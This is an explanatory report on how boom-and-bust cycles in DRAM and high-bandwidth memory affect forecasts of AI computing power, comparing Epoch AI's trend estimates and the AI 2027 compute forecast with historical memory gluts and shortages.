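# Memory Chip Boom and Bust Cycles and AI Compute Forecasts

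## How AI computing power depends on memory chips

Memory chips hold the data that a processor works on. Every computer has them, including AI accelerators, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The memory business has been unstable for decades. In an upcycle, memory is short, prices rise and manufacturers build factories. In a downcycle, those factories produce more than customers want and prices fall. AI demand caused the shortage of 2024 to 2026. People who forecast AI progress often start by estimating how much computing power the world will have, and often do this by extending a smooth growth curve. Memory has rarely followed such a curve, and it is unclear how much its ups and downs affect the growth of computing power.

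### DRAM, flash and HBM

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of computers. It stores each bit in a cell with one transistor and one microscopic capacitor, which is either charged or uncharged to represent a 1 or a 0. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second, and it loses all its data when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its data without power, but it is slow to read and wears out with repeated writing, so computers use it mainly for storage.

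High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked vertically. The maker places eight or twelve thinned DRAM dies (a die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer) on top of a base die, and vertical wires through the silicon carry power and signals upward. Each wire between a stack and the processor runs at an ordinary speed. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that HBM's advantage comes from having more than a thousand of these wires per stack, so many bits travel at once.

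Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. The table uses ballpark figures for typical parts, taken from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* by Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026). The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

| Part | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds |
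| LPDDR5 module (low-power DRAM) | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| DDR5 module (ordinary server DRAM) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes |

Memory chips sell at either a contract price, which large buyers negotiate for a period, or a spot price, which applies to a single immediate sale. Headlines about memory prices may refer to either, and the two can move by very different amounts. Analysts measure output in bits and call its yearly increase bit growth, which can be strong even in a year when prices collapse.

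### Why an AI chip needs so much of it

A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers set by training, and a chip running the model needs them in nearby memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, considers a model with a trillion weights, which fills 500 GB at half a byte per weight. A current Nvidia accelerator, the B300, holds 288 GB, so operators have to spread such a model over several chips. The chips must also hold the key-value cache, a record of the conversation so far that the model uses to generate each new token (a word or piece of a word). For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 670 GB of weights, *BOOST* (2026) puts the cache at 1 GB per user for a context of 32,000 tokens. At that length, the caches of 670 simultaneous users take up as much memory as the weights.

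Memory capacity determines whether the model fits, and bandwidth limits how fast it can answer, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip must read the weights and the cache again for each. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 GB of HBM and reads it at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. If a model fills those 80 GB and uses all its weights for every token, one pass through memory takes about 24 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most about 42 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

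Engineers express the general rule as a "roofline", which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives in this form:

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches. The value of I is high when the chip processes a prompt, because it handles all the tokens together and reuses each weight many times, and low when it generates the answer.

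Operators can raise I by serving many users together, so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. Epoch AI calculated the effect for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, running the trillion-weight model Kimi K2.6. With B users at once, each sending 8,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back, moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 1.5B milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the slower one determines the total time. They are equal at roughly 870 users, and with fewer users memory is the limit. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to real benchmark runs, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth (a figure that also absorbs delays between chips), so memory remains the limit at higher numbers of users than the rated speeds imply.

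Training is more like reading a prompt, a kind of work that Ma and Patterson describe as often limited by arithmetic speed. But a growing part of training is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, and Patel and colleagues point out that a huge part of this is text generation. Memory bandwidth has also lagged behind arithmetic speed. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

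### One accelerator, from wafer to server

A B300 accelerator combines parts from two industries. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor dies on wafers, typically 300 mm across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes. One of three memory companies (SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron) makes the HBM. Each B300 has 288 GB of HBM in eight 36 GB stacks. Each stack contains twelve 3 GB DRAM dies, so one accelerator needs 96 working DRAM dies.

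Even if each layer in an HBM stack bonds correctly 99% of the time, a stack of twelve fails more than one time in ten. The vertical wires connecting the layers also take up room on every die. SK Hynix's ordinary DDR4 stores 85% more data per square millimetre than its HBM3, according to figures from Patel and colleagues. A wafer used for HBM therefore yields much less memory than one used for ordinary DRAM. Since makers can convert production lines from one to the other, a boom in HBM takes supply away from phones and PCs.

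TSMC then sets the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains only wiring, because a circuit board cannot carry a thousand fine wires per stack. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The stacks have to sit right at the processor's edge, and other connections already take up two of its four edges, so designers can add memory mainly by making the stacks taller.

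High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the most expensive component of leading US-designed AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM's share of their component cost grew from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

The finished accelerator goes into a server, which needs the other kinds of memory too. GIGABYTE's *DLB2 CB3 datasheet* describes a server tray that holds four B300-class accelerators with 288 GB of HBM each, two 480 GB blocks of low-power DRAM for the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators, and eight bays for flash drives. Lenovo offers 3.84-terabyte drives for those bays, so a full tray holds about 31 terabytes of flash. The flash stores the operating system and acts as a fast local cache, according to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*.

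A rack has 18 trays and 72 accelerators, with 20.7 terabytes of HBM and about 17 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. For the next generation, Vera Rubin, Nvidia specifies the same amount of HBM per rack but up to 54 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. AI data centres are thus becoming more exposed to the ordinary DRAM market, where most of the industry's past booms and busts took place.

### From chips to capability

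A forecast of computing power, or compute, starts by multiplying the number of chips made by the performance of each. Chips differ a good deal, so forecasters convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) defines this unit by peak 8-bit operations per second, so a chip that can do twice as many as an H100 counts as two H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of one.

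The chip counts are estimates. Nvidia reports revenue but rarely reports how many chips it sells, so You and colleagues divide the revenue by estimated prices. Their estimate for the Blackwell generation up to October 2025 was about 2.5 million chips, compared with the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed. The method's accuracy depends on the assumed prices, so it will overcount chips if more expensive memory raises accelerator prices and the assumed prices lag behind.

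Multiplying the number of new chips by the performance of each gives compute additions, the computing power added in a quarter or a year. The compute stock is the sum of all additions minus whatever owners have retired. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, which implies additions of about 13 million in 2025. Perhaps 16 million of the 20 million were running, since installation takes time.

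The difference between stock and additions matters when supply is uneven, because a drop in production always reduces the stock by a smaller percentage than it reduces additions. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. As an illustration, growth at that rate from the 2025 figures would bring additions in 2026 to 33 million and the stock to 53 million. If additions were a fifth lower, the stock would end the year at about 47 million, an eighth lower. The larger the existing stock is relative to new output, the smaller the percentage drop in the stock.

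The leading AI labs use only part of this. Five hyperscalers (the giant cloud and internet companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, and labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6 million H100e for the top five labs. In 2025, OpenAI divided its share roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training.

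More compute helps improve AI models by allowing larger training runs and more of the experiments that lead to better methods. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) ranks compute among the most important inputs to training a new model. But a lab with a fixed amount of compute can still improve its models through better methods, so a shortfall in compute does not reduce progress by the same percentage.

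One drawback of H100e is that it ignores memory. The H200 is essentially an H100 with 141 GB of HBM instead of 80 GB, but by 8-bit arithmetic it still counts as one H100. The gap can be large in aggregate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured by 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If memory had been scarcer, some of the loss could have reduced agent capacity without reducing measured compute.

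### Two ways to forecast, and where memory enters

Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured growth rate will continue. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends hold, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. The same method can be applied to spending. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex), their spending on data centres and equipment, has been growing about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), and Epoch AI accordingly expects roughly two- to threefold annual growth. Neither calculation includes memory as a separate item. Its past effect is already part of the measured growth rates, so extrapolating them means assuming that this effect will stay about the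 same.

A bottom-up forecast estimates each input to chip production and takes the scarcest as the limit:

$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\frac{\text{HBM supply}}{\text{HBM per chip}},\; \frac{\text{packaging capacity}}{\text{packaging per chip}},\; \frac{\text{processor wafers}}{\text{wafers per chip}}\right)$$

The industry can make at most a million B300s from 288 million GB of HBM, even if TSMC has spare processor dies. The same memory would have been enough for 3.6 million H100s, so forecasters have to predict chip designs as well as factory output. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a reverse calculation as a check, which works out the HBM, packaging and wafers that estimated chip sales would have required and compares them with what the industry supplied. Bottom-up forecasts have the advantage of counting memory separately, but they need an estimate of future HBM supply.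 That supply depends on how much memory makers invest, and their investment has always risen and fallen with prices.

The question is whether the memory industry's swings add volatility to AI compute that the usual forecasts leave out, and whether that volatility is large enough to change when AI reaches a given level of capability. One view is that compute will keep growing much as before, because AI companies will pay whatever memory costs. A second is that the old cycle will return, with today's high prices financing too many factories and leading to a glut and a slump in investment. A third is that the current shortage will last, because AI demand will keep growing faster than memory makers can or will expand, and that it will keep compute below its trend for years.

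## The case for extrapolating the compute trend

Extending the compute trend requires only that memory shortages and gluts do not push AI compute far from its path, and so far they have not. AI compute grew fast both in 2023, when memory makers had a glut, and in 2025, when they had a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that additions to AI compute in 2025 were 2.7 times those in 2024.

A longer record also supports extrapolating the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a period that included several memory industry cycles. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended the same rate as a baseline for future growth, before allowing for bottlenecks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training compute could have grown smoothly even if chip production had not. A lab can train a bigger model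 by renting more of the existing chips or running them for longer.

One reason to expect the trend to hold is that AI companies can usually outbid other users of memory. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to generate them was growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% between the start of the year and May, yet the labs kept signing contracts for more compute. Phone makers face the same memory prices, but their customers can keep their old phones, so much of the shortage falls on phones and PCs.

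But as of June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that the combined capex of the five hyperscalers would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise capital or run down savings to keep outbidding everyone else.

Another reason is that errors in separate inputs can cancel. A forecaster who expects too many Nvidia chips may still get the total right if Google receives more chips than expected. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100e. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that jump helped sustain the growth of global additions.

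Errors cancel like this only when they are independent, and errors in forecasts of memory supply mostly are not. Nvidia's and Google's chips both need HBM, so a shortage affects both. The scarcest input also limits output, so a surplus of one input does not make up for a shortage of another. Suppose HBM and packaging each have an even, independent chance of coming in 10% above or 10% below forecast. Chip output is then 10% below forecast unless both inputs are above forecast, which happens one time in four. On average, output is 5% below forecast, even though neither input forecast was biased.

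### Epoch AI's measured growth rates

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. But it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, measured in H100 equivalents, so 3.3-fold is the growth rate of additions to capacity. Epoch AI reported in October that quarterly additions had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That was down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and companies were rushing to respond to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

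Both figures therefore describe the same quantity and differ mostly because of their starting dates. A line fitted to the January data from the first quarter of 2024 onward gives about 2.7-fold a year, close to October's 2.5. In the January data, the changes from each third quarter to the next are as follows.

| Third quarter to third quarter | All makers in the data | Nvidia only |
|---|---|---|
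| 2022 to 2023 | 5.3x | 4.6x |
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.5x | 2.4x |
| 2024 to 2025 | 2.9x | 2.9x |

The middle figure in the column for all makers is too high, which makes growth appear to slow steadily. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in the first quarter of 2024, when they supplied about 25% of that quarter's compute. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal, since these makers accounted for less than 10% of production up to then. That reasoning works well for the total stock of compute but less well for a line fitted to quarterly sales.

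Nvidia's own figures, which cover the whole period, instead show that its growth dipped in the year before the Blackwell generation arrived and then recovered. In the latest data, Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024. The slowing was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests that it may reflect a lull before Rubin, which the earlier dip before Blackwell makes plausible. Still, the period since 2024 contains only about ten quarters, too few to rule out a modest slowdown, and a memory shortage would have had its effect in those quarters.

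The series is also smoother than real deliveries. When data cover a year, a half-year or a fiscal quarter, Epoch AI spreads them evenly over time, according to its *AI Chip Sales* documentation. Amazon's Trainium2, for example, appears as exactly 125,000 chips in every quarter of 2024. This smoothing could hide a dip of a quarter or two caused by a memory shortage. The series is therefore better evidence that no large, lasting shortfall occurred than that supply was steady.

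Growth is slower over a longer period. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips, a measure of stock rather than additions, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. Two years of growth at 2.5-fold a year multiplies additions by about 6, while 3.3-fold growth multiplies them by about 11. After five years the factors are 98 and 391. An extrapolation can therefore be off by a factor of four after five years, even if nothing disrupts the memory industry.

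### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the best-known forecast to include memory explicitly. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research by the end of 2027. The forecast estimated that the world had 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in early 2025 and would have 100 million by December 2027. It multiplies growth in chip production by growth in chip efficiency, or performance per unit area of silicon.

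For production, Dean looked at processor wafers, advanced packaging and HBM. Wafers were not a worry before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced families of production lines in 2023, and even if output doubled every year they would need no more than about 40% by 2027. HBM was tighter. Makers had reportedly expanded HBM production 2.5-fold in 2024, but SK Hynix expected demand to grow only 1.6-fold a year from then on. Dean expected the industry to beat that and double its output each year, then divided by 1.2 because taller stacks, going from eight layers to twelve and sixteen, are harder to make. The packaging estimate uses the same two numbers, with TSMC's announced expansion of 1.6-fold a year in place of SK Hynix's projection. For efficiency, Dean extended Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35-fold a year:

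$$\frac{2.0}{1.2} \approx 1.65, \qquad 1.65 \times 1.35 \approx 2.25$$

If compute grows 2.25-fold a year, 10 million H100e becomes roughly 93 million in two and three-quarter years. Dean also added a little for chips that AI companies would design with AI's help in 2027. The forecast for each year is below.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, in H100-sized units of silicon | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
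| Performance per unit of silicon (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Compute additions (H100e) | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Compute stock at year end (H100e) | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Total cost per H100e | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| AI data-centre spending | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |

The fall in cost from $25,000 to $15,000 in two years means that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, nearly the same as Epoch AI's historical trend for chips. Dean therefore accounted for memory in the number of chips, but not separately in their cost.

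*Can scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, had already treated HBM and packaging as limits on chip production. Dean checked the forecast's starting point against this study, which estimated that Google and Amazon each had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e at the start of 2024, and that Microsoft and Meta each had 150,000 to 600,000. These ranges were wide even for chips that companies had already bought, so nobody could forecast the 2027 total very precisely, whatever happened to HBM.

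### The forecast against what happened

Dean forecast a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million. A 10% miss is a good result, but it was that small partly because Dean overestimated the starting stock and underestimated growth. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply a little under 7 million. They also imply that the stock roughly tripled during 2025, compared with 2.1-fold growth in the forecast. Additions during the year were forecast at 11 million and estimated at about 13 million.

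Dean was right about which inputs were scarce. In March 2026 Epoch AI reported that packaging and HBM, not processor dies, had limited AI chip production in 2025. Evidently, either the supply of both grew faster than Dean expected or chip companies made better use of it. If efficiency improved 1.35-fold as expected, the 2.7-fold growth in additions means that production doubled, which was Dean's raw rate before the deduction for difficulty.

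The figures for 2026 are incomplete, but they point to a larger overshoot. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will end the year at 53 million H100e, a third more than Dean's 40 million. If Epoch AI's November figure of 2.6-fold growth in capacity holds for the calendar year, the stock will reach about 52 million.

The world would need to add 47 million H100e in 2027 to go from 53 million to Dean's 100 million. That is 1.4 times the additions of 2026, far below the usual growth rate. The forecast could therefore come true even if a memory shortage slowed growth sharply in 2027.

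Power supply looks unlikely to stop the compute trend. Dean's figures imply that AI data centres will need an extra 33 gigawatts in 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect about 50 gigawatts of new capacity that year, and count more than 24 gigawatts already in advanced construction. They also warn that the shortage could shift from power to chips.

The cost forecast has been less accurate. Dean expected $600 billion of AI data-centre spending in 2026, and in May Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. That would be up to two-thirds more money than Dean forecast, for perhaps a third more compute. The comparison is rough, because some of the money pays for buildings that will hold later chips, but it does not suggest that costs are falling as fast as Dean assumed.

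Nvidia's prices show how adding memory can raise the price of compute. Epoch AI's January data assume $25,000 for an H100, $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for a B300. Both newer chips count as about 2.5 H100e, so the price per H100e fell from $25,000 to about $14,600 with the B200, then rose to about $17,000 with the B300, which has about 50% more memory. In a separate Epoch AI series, performance per dollar is about a third higher for the B300 generation than for its predecessor, probably because the series counts the newer chip's faster 4-bit arithmetic. Dean's cost per H100e, which also covers the data centre, would not reflect the improvements in memory or 4-bit arithmetic.

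### Longer lead times

Some Epoch AI researchers doubt that the trend can continue, for a reason unrelated to memory prices. In an essay written after mid-2025, Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to the lead time, the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A lab that needs less than $30 million of computing can rent it almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, and building a data centre for several billion dollars takes one to two years. At larger scales, chip factories need new equipment, which takes about two years. At around $300 billion, the industry needs new factories, which take four to five years.

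Lead times matter because investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold increase in one step. They pay for a smaller increase and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next, and each round takes longer as the projects grow. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Simply extrapolating that growth puts a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and including the accumulated delays moves the date to about 2035.

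Epoch AI gives several reasons why the effect could be smaller. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas one to two years is normal. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for deployment, and each tenfold increase might add only four months. Spending has not slowed since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. This does not refute the argument, because a lab can temporarily outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

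The essay's constraints do not include memory. Its entries for factories are based on TSMC and its equipment suppliers, although memory makers also take years to build factories. The argument implies only a gradual slowdown, but long lead times can also cause a glut when factories ordered during a shortage all open at once.

### What each forecast leaves out

| Forecast | How memory enters | What is missing |
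|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend in chip sales | Through its effect on past sales | Any future change in memory supply |
| Capex growth times chip cost-effectiveness | Through its effect on past chip prices | A rise in memory prices that makes each dollar buy less compute |
| Dean's forecast | HBM output grows 1.65-fold every year | Price swings, uneven growth and the memory makers' response to prices |
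| Epoch AI's lead-time argument | Not at all | The memory makers' own lead times, and the risk of overbuilding |

The confidence interval around the sales trend reflects how widely past quarters scatter around a straight line, so it captures little of the uncertainty about a kind of memory market that the data do not contain. Since 2022 there has been only one glut and one shortage, and AI chips accounted for far less memory demand during the glut than they do now.

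Dean's calculation also leaves out growth in memory per unit of silicon. HBM output and chip output can both grow 1.65-fold only if that ratio stays constant. But a B300 has 288 GB for roughly twice the silicon of an H100, or about 144 GB per H100-sized piece, 80% more than the H100 has. If designers keep adding memory at that pace, the same HBM will support fewer chips than the forecast implies, though each chip may do more useful work.

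A forecast that ignores the memory cycle may still be fairly accurate if the cycle averages out within a couple of years. The estimates here start from Dean's 2025 figures, assume that HBM limits production, and leave out the small addition for AI-designed chips. If HBM grows 1.65-fold in both 2026 and 2027, the stock reaches 97 million H100e. If the same total growth comes as a 2.2-fold rise in one year and a 1.24-fold rise in the other, the stock reaches 105 million when the larger rise comes first and 91 million when it comes second, both within a tenth of the smooth forecast. Extrapolation does badly when the cycle lowers average growth. If HBM grows only 1.3-fold in both years, the stock reaches 71 million, about a quarter below the smooth forecast.

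## The case that memory will boom and bust as it always has

In Dean's forecast, HBM output grows by 65% every year. Memory makers have rarely increased output so steadily. The industry has alternated between shortage and glut since the 1970s, as Kerekes explained in *a simple guide to semiconductor memory boom-bust cycles* (2016). A slump in 1985 preceded a 1988 shortage so severe that the Chicago Tribune compared it to the 1970s oil shortages, according to Ernie (2016), who writes the technology newsletter Tedium. The industry analyst Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, counts 14 "recessive growth periods" in the chip market as a whole.

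People who expect another bust argue that the way companies make and sell memory produces gluts even when demand is real and growing, so their case does not depend on AI demand being a bubble.

### How a shortage turns into a glut

DRAM is a standard product. Micron's *Form 10-K* (1996) described the company's main memory chips as "essentially interchangeable" with its competitors'. Buyers can therefore switch suppliers over a small difference in price, so makers compete mostly on cost per bit. A maker that cannot cut its costs as fast as prices fall goes out of business. The 4-megabit chip, for example, sold for about $40 when the leading makers began mass production and for about $2 within four years (Lee, *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, 2015).

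Demand for memory can change in months, when a new operating system needs more of it or a new kind of device catches on. Supply changes far more slowly. A factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and the maker then needs more time to reach full volume with few defective chips. A sudden rise in demand therefore raises prices first. The high prices give every maker a reason to build and the cash to do it, so they tend to build at the same time.

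Memory makers also build without knowing what their rivals know. *Competing Under Asymmetric Information*, an economics paper, models DRAM makers that must choose output and capacity before they know demand, and finds that makers and customers both do better when the makers share their information. This suggests that some of the overbuilding happens because makers fail to coordinate. But the result depends on prices falling slowly when makers overproduce, which is hard to reconcile with some of the crashes described below.

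Once a factory is built, its owner has little reason to stop production. Suppose a chip costs $4 to make: $2.50 for its share of the building and equipment, and $1.50 for materials, power and labour. If the price falls to $2, the maker loses $2 on each chip it sells. If it stops production, it loses $2.50 per chip, because it has already spent the money on the factory. It should keep running until the price drops below $1.50, the cash cost. Even so, makers cut back in the worst slumps. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports that memory factories run at about 95% of capacity in a strong upcycle and as little as 50% in a bad downcycle.

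Managers have their own reasons to delay those cuts. Hutcheson points out in *Memory Gluts* (Chip History, June 2015) that depreciation charges are highest at the end of an investment boom, so cutting output then raises the reported cost of every remaining chip. Storing the surplus is no better, because memory loses value in storage. Cutting output may also lose market share, and colleagues will blame the manager for that, whereas they will blame low prices on the market.

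Makers even add output during a slump by moving to new process generations. Each generation has smaller memory cells, so a wafer holds more bits and each bit costs less. Lee cites industry estimates from the late 2000s that moving from 70- to 60-nanometre production raised output by about 30%, that refinements within a generation could add another 20%, and that the 50-nanometre generation would add 40% to 50% over the previous one.

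For a single company, upgrading is a sensible response to falling prices. In one quarter in early 1997, according to The Motley Fool's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis*, Micron's average selling price fell 18%, but the company produced 55% more megabits and its gross margin on chips rose from 24% to 32%. When every maker upgrades, the extra bits push the price down further. This effect is weaker than it used to be. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density has only doubled in the past decade, compared with roughly a hundredfold increase per decade when progress was fastest. Still, Samsung gets about 70% more bits from a wafer with its newest generation, 1c, than with its older 1a.

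Buyers make the swings larger. In a shortage, suppliers ration their chips, so a customer who needs 100 and expects to receive half of any order will ask for 200. The supplier cannot tell the extra 100 from real demand. Once supply improves, the customer may receive 150, use 100 and store 50, then order only 50 the next time. Its orders have fallen by three-quarters, although it still uses 100 chips each period.

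### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers shows how the delay in supply can cause a cycle by itself. Let P be the price of memory and Q the quantity, in arbitrary units. Buyers want less when the price is high, and makers supply an amount that depends on the price one period earlier, when they decided how much to build:

$$\text{demand: } Q_t = 150 - 0.5P_t, \qquad \text{supply: } Q_t = 50 + 0.4P_{t-1}$$

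The market is in balance at a price of 111 and a quantity of 94. Then demand permanently rises by 20 units, so buyers want 170 − 0.5P.

| Period | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise in demand | 111 | 94 |
| 1 | 151 | 94 |
| 2 | 119 | 110 |
| 3 | 145 | 98 |
| 4 | 124 | 108 |

In period 1 the makers can supply only the 94 units they planned for, and buyers bid the price up to 151. At that price, makers build enough to supply 110 units in period 2, which they can sell only by cutting the price to 119. The lower price leads them to build less, so there is another shortage in period 3. Demand rose only once, yet the market keeps swinging around its new balance, a price of 133 and a quantity of 103. Each swing in price is 0.8 times as large as the last, which is the ratio of the two slopes (0.4 / 0.5). If makers responded to price more strongly than buyers did, the ratio would be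 above one and the swings would grow.

Economists call this a cobweb model. They call the pattern a hog cycle because pig farmers long bred more pigs when pork was expensive and then all brought them to market at the same time.

Price moves much more than quantity in the model. Price first jumps 36% with no change in quantity, and over the whole sequence quantity never rises more than 17% above its starting level. This matters for compute forecasts because AI companies need bits, and memory output can stay fairly steady even when prices swing widely.

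The model is wrong about period 3, where output falls from 110 to 98. Makers would have to close more than a tenth of their factories, and factories mostly stay open. If they never close, output stays at 110 and the price stays at 119 until demand grows. Under the supply rule, makers want more than 110 units of capacity only if the price is above 151, and demand has to rise by another 16 units to bring the price back to that level. The glut therefore lasts one period if demand grows by 16 units a period, and four periods if it grows by 4. In a growing market, then, a bust usually pauses the growth of output, and the pause is short if demand is growing fast.

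The makers in the model also assume that today's price will last, though real executives have had fifty years to learn not to. Kerekes notes that the hog cycle leaves out competition between suppliers, and the industry's history suggests that competition is often why makers knowingly overbuild.

### The Windows boom, 1993 to 1996

Microsoft Windows replaced text commands with graphics, which needed far more memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that the DRAM in an average PC rose from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8, while PC shipments were growing at double-digit rates. Memory makers were unprepared because a long downturn in the late 1980s had held back investment. Demand exceeded supply in 1993 and 1994, even with most factories running at full capacity.

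Patel and colleagues say that prices rose sharply, but Micron's *Form 10-K/A* (1996) describes the company's prices as "relatively stable" from fiscal 1993 to fiscal 1995. Stable prices are still a sign of shortage in a business where costs fall every year, and Micron's gross margin on memory reached 65% in fiscal 1995.

Japanese and Korean makers built aggressively. At one point the chip industry's capital spending exceeded 30% of the value of its production, and companies announced about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996. The risk was known by March 1995, when the market research firm Dataquest briefed clients on whether PCs could absorb the new capacity (*1995-1996 DRAM Fab Outlook*, 1995). By the following spring, Dataquest (1996) was reporting that orders and delivery times were falling while inventories rose, as one would expect if buyers had been over-ordering.

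The price of Micron's main product, the 4-megabit chip, fell 78% between December 1995 and August 1996. Over the same fiscal year, Micron produced about 95% more megabits than the year before. It used only 17% more wafers, and the rest of the increase came from larger wafers, smaller chips, denser products and fewer defects. Its memory revenue fell just 3%, because it shipped 77% more megabits at an average price about 45% lower.

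Investment suffered more. Micron indefinitely halted work on its unfinished factory in Lehi, Utah, and warned that it might not have enough cash of its own for the roughly $500 million it planned to spend in fiscal 1997. It estimated that each 25-cent fall in the price per megabit had cost it about $200 million in cash flow.

The slump continued well after 1996. Dataquest predicted, apparently in 1997, that the price of the 16-megabit chip would rise by 50% to 75% from about $8, according to Tech Monitor. But The Motley Fool reported that Micron's average price for that chip fell from about $12 to about $6.50 over its fiscal 1997. Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008* records that the price of a bit of DRAM fell by at least half in 1997 and again in 1998.

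### The chicken game and the short recovery, 2006 to 2012

The next such pair of years was 2007 and 2008. Lee traces the crash to a shortage in 2006. PC makers had underestimated their own sales, partly because China had become the second-largest PC market, and Samsung had moved some production from DRAM to flash, which Apple needed for the iPod Nano. Prices rose and every DRAM maker became profitable. Taiwan's Powerchip had an operating margin of 43% in the last quarter of 2006.

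Makers also expected a repeat of the Windows boom. Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista, and industry experts predicted it would at least double the memory in a PC. Credit was cheap, and Taiwan's financial sector provided about $25 billion to the island's DRAM makers. But many users delayed or avoided upgrading to Vista, and by April 2007 contract prices were close to cash cost.

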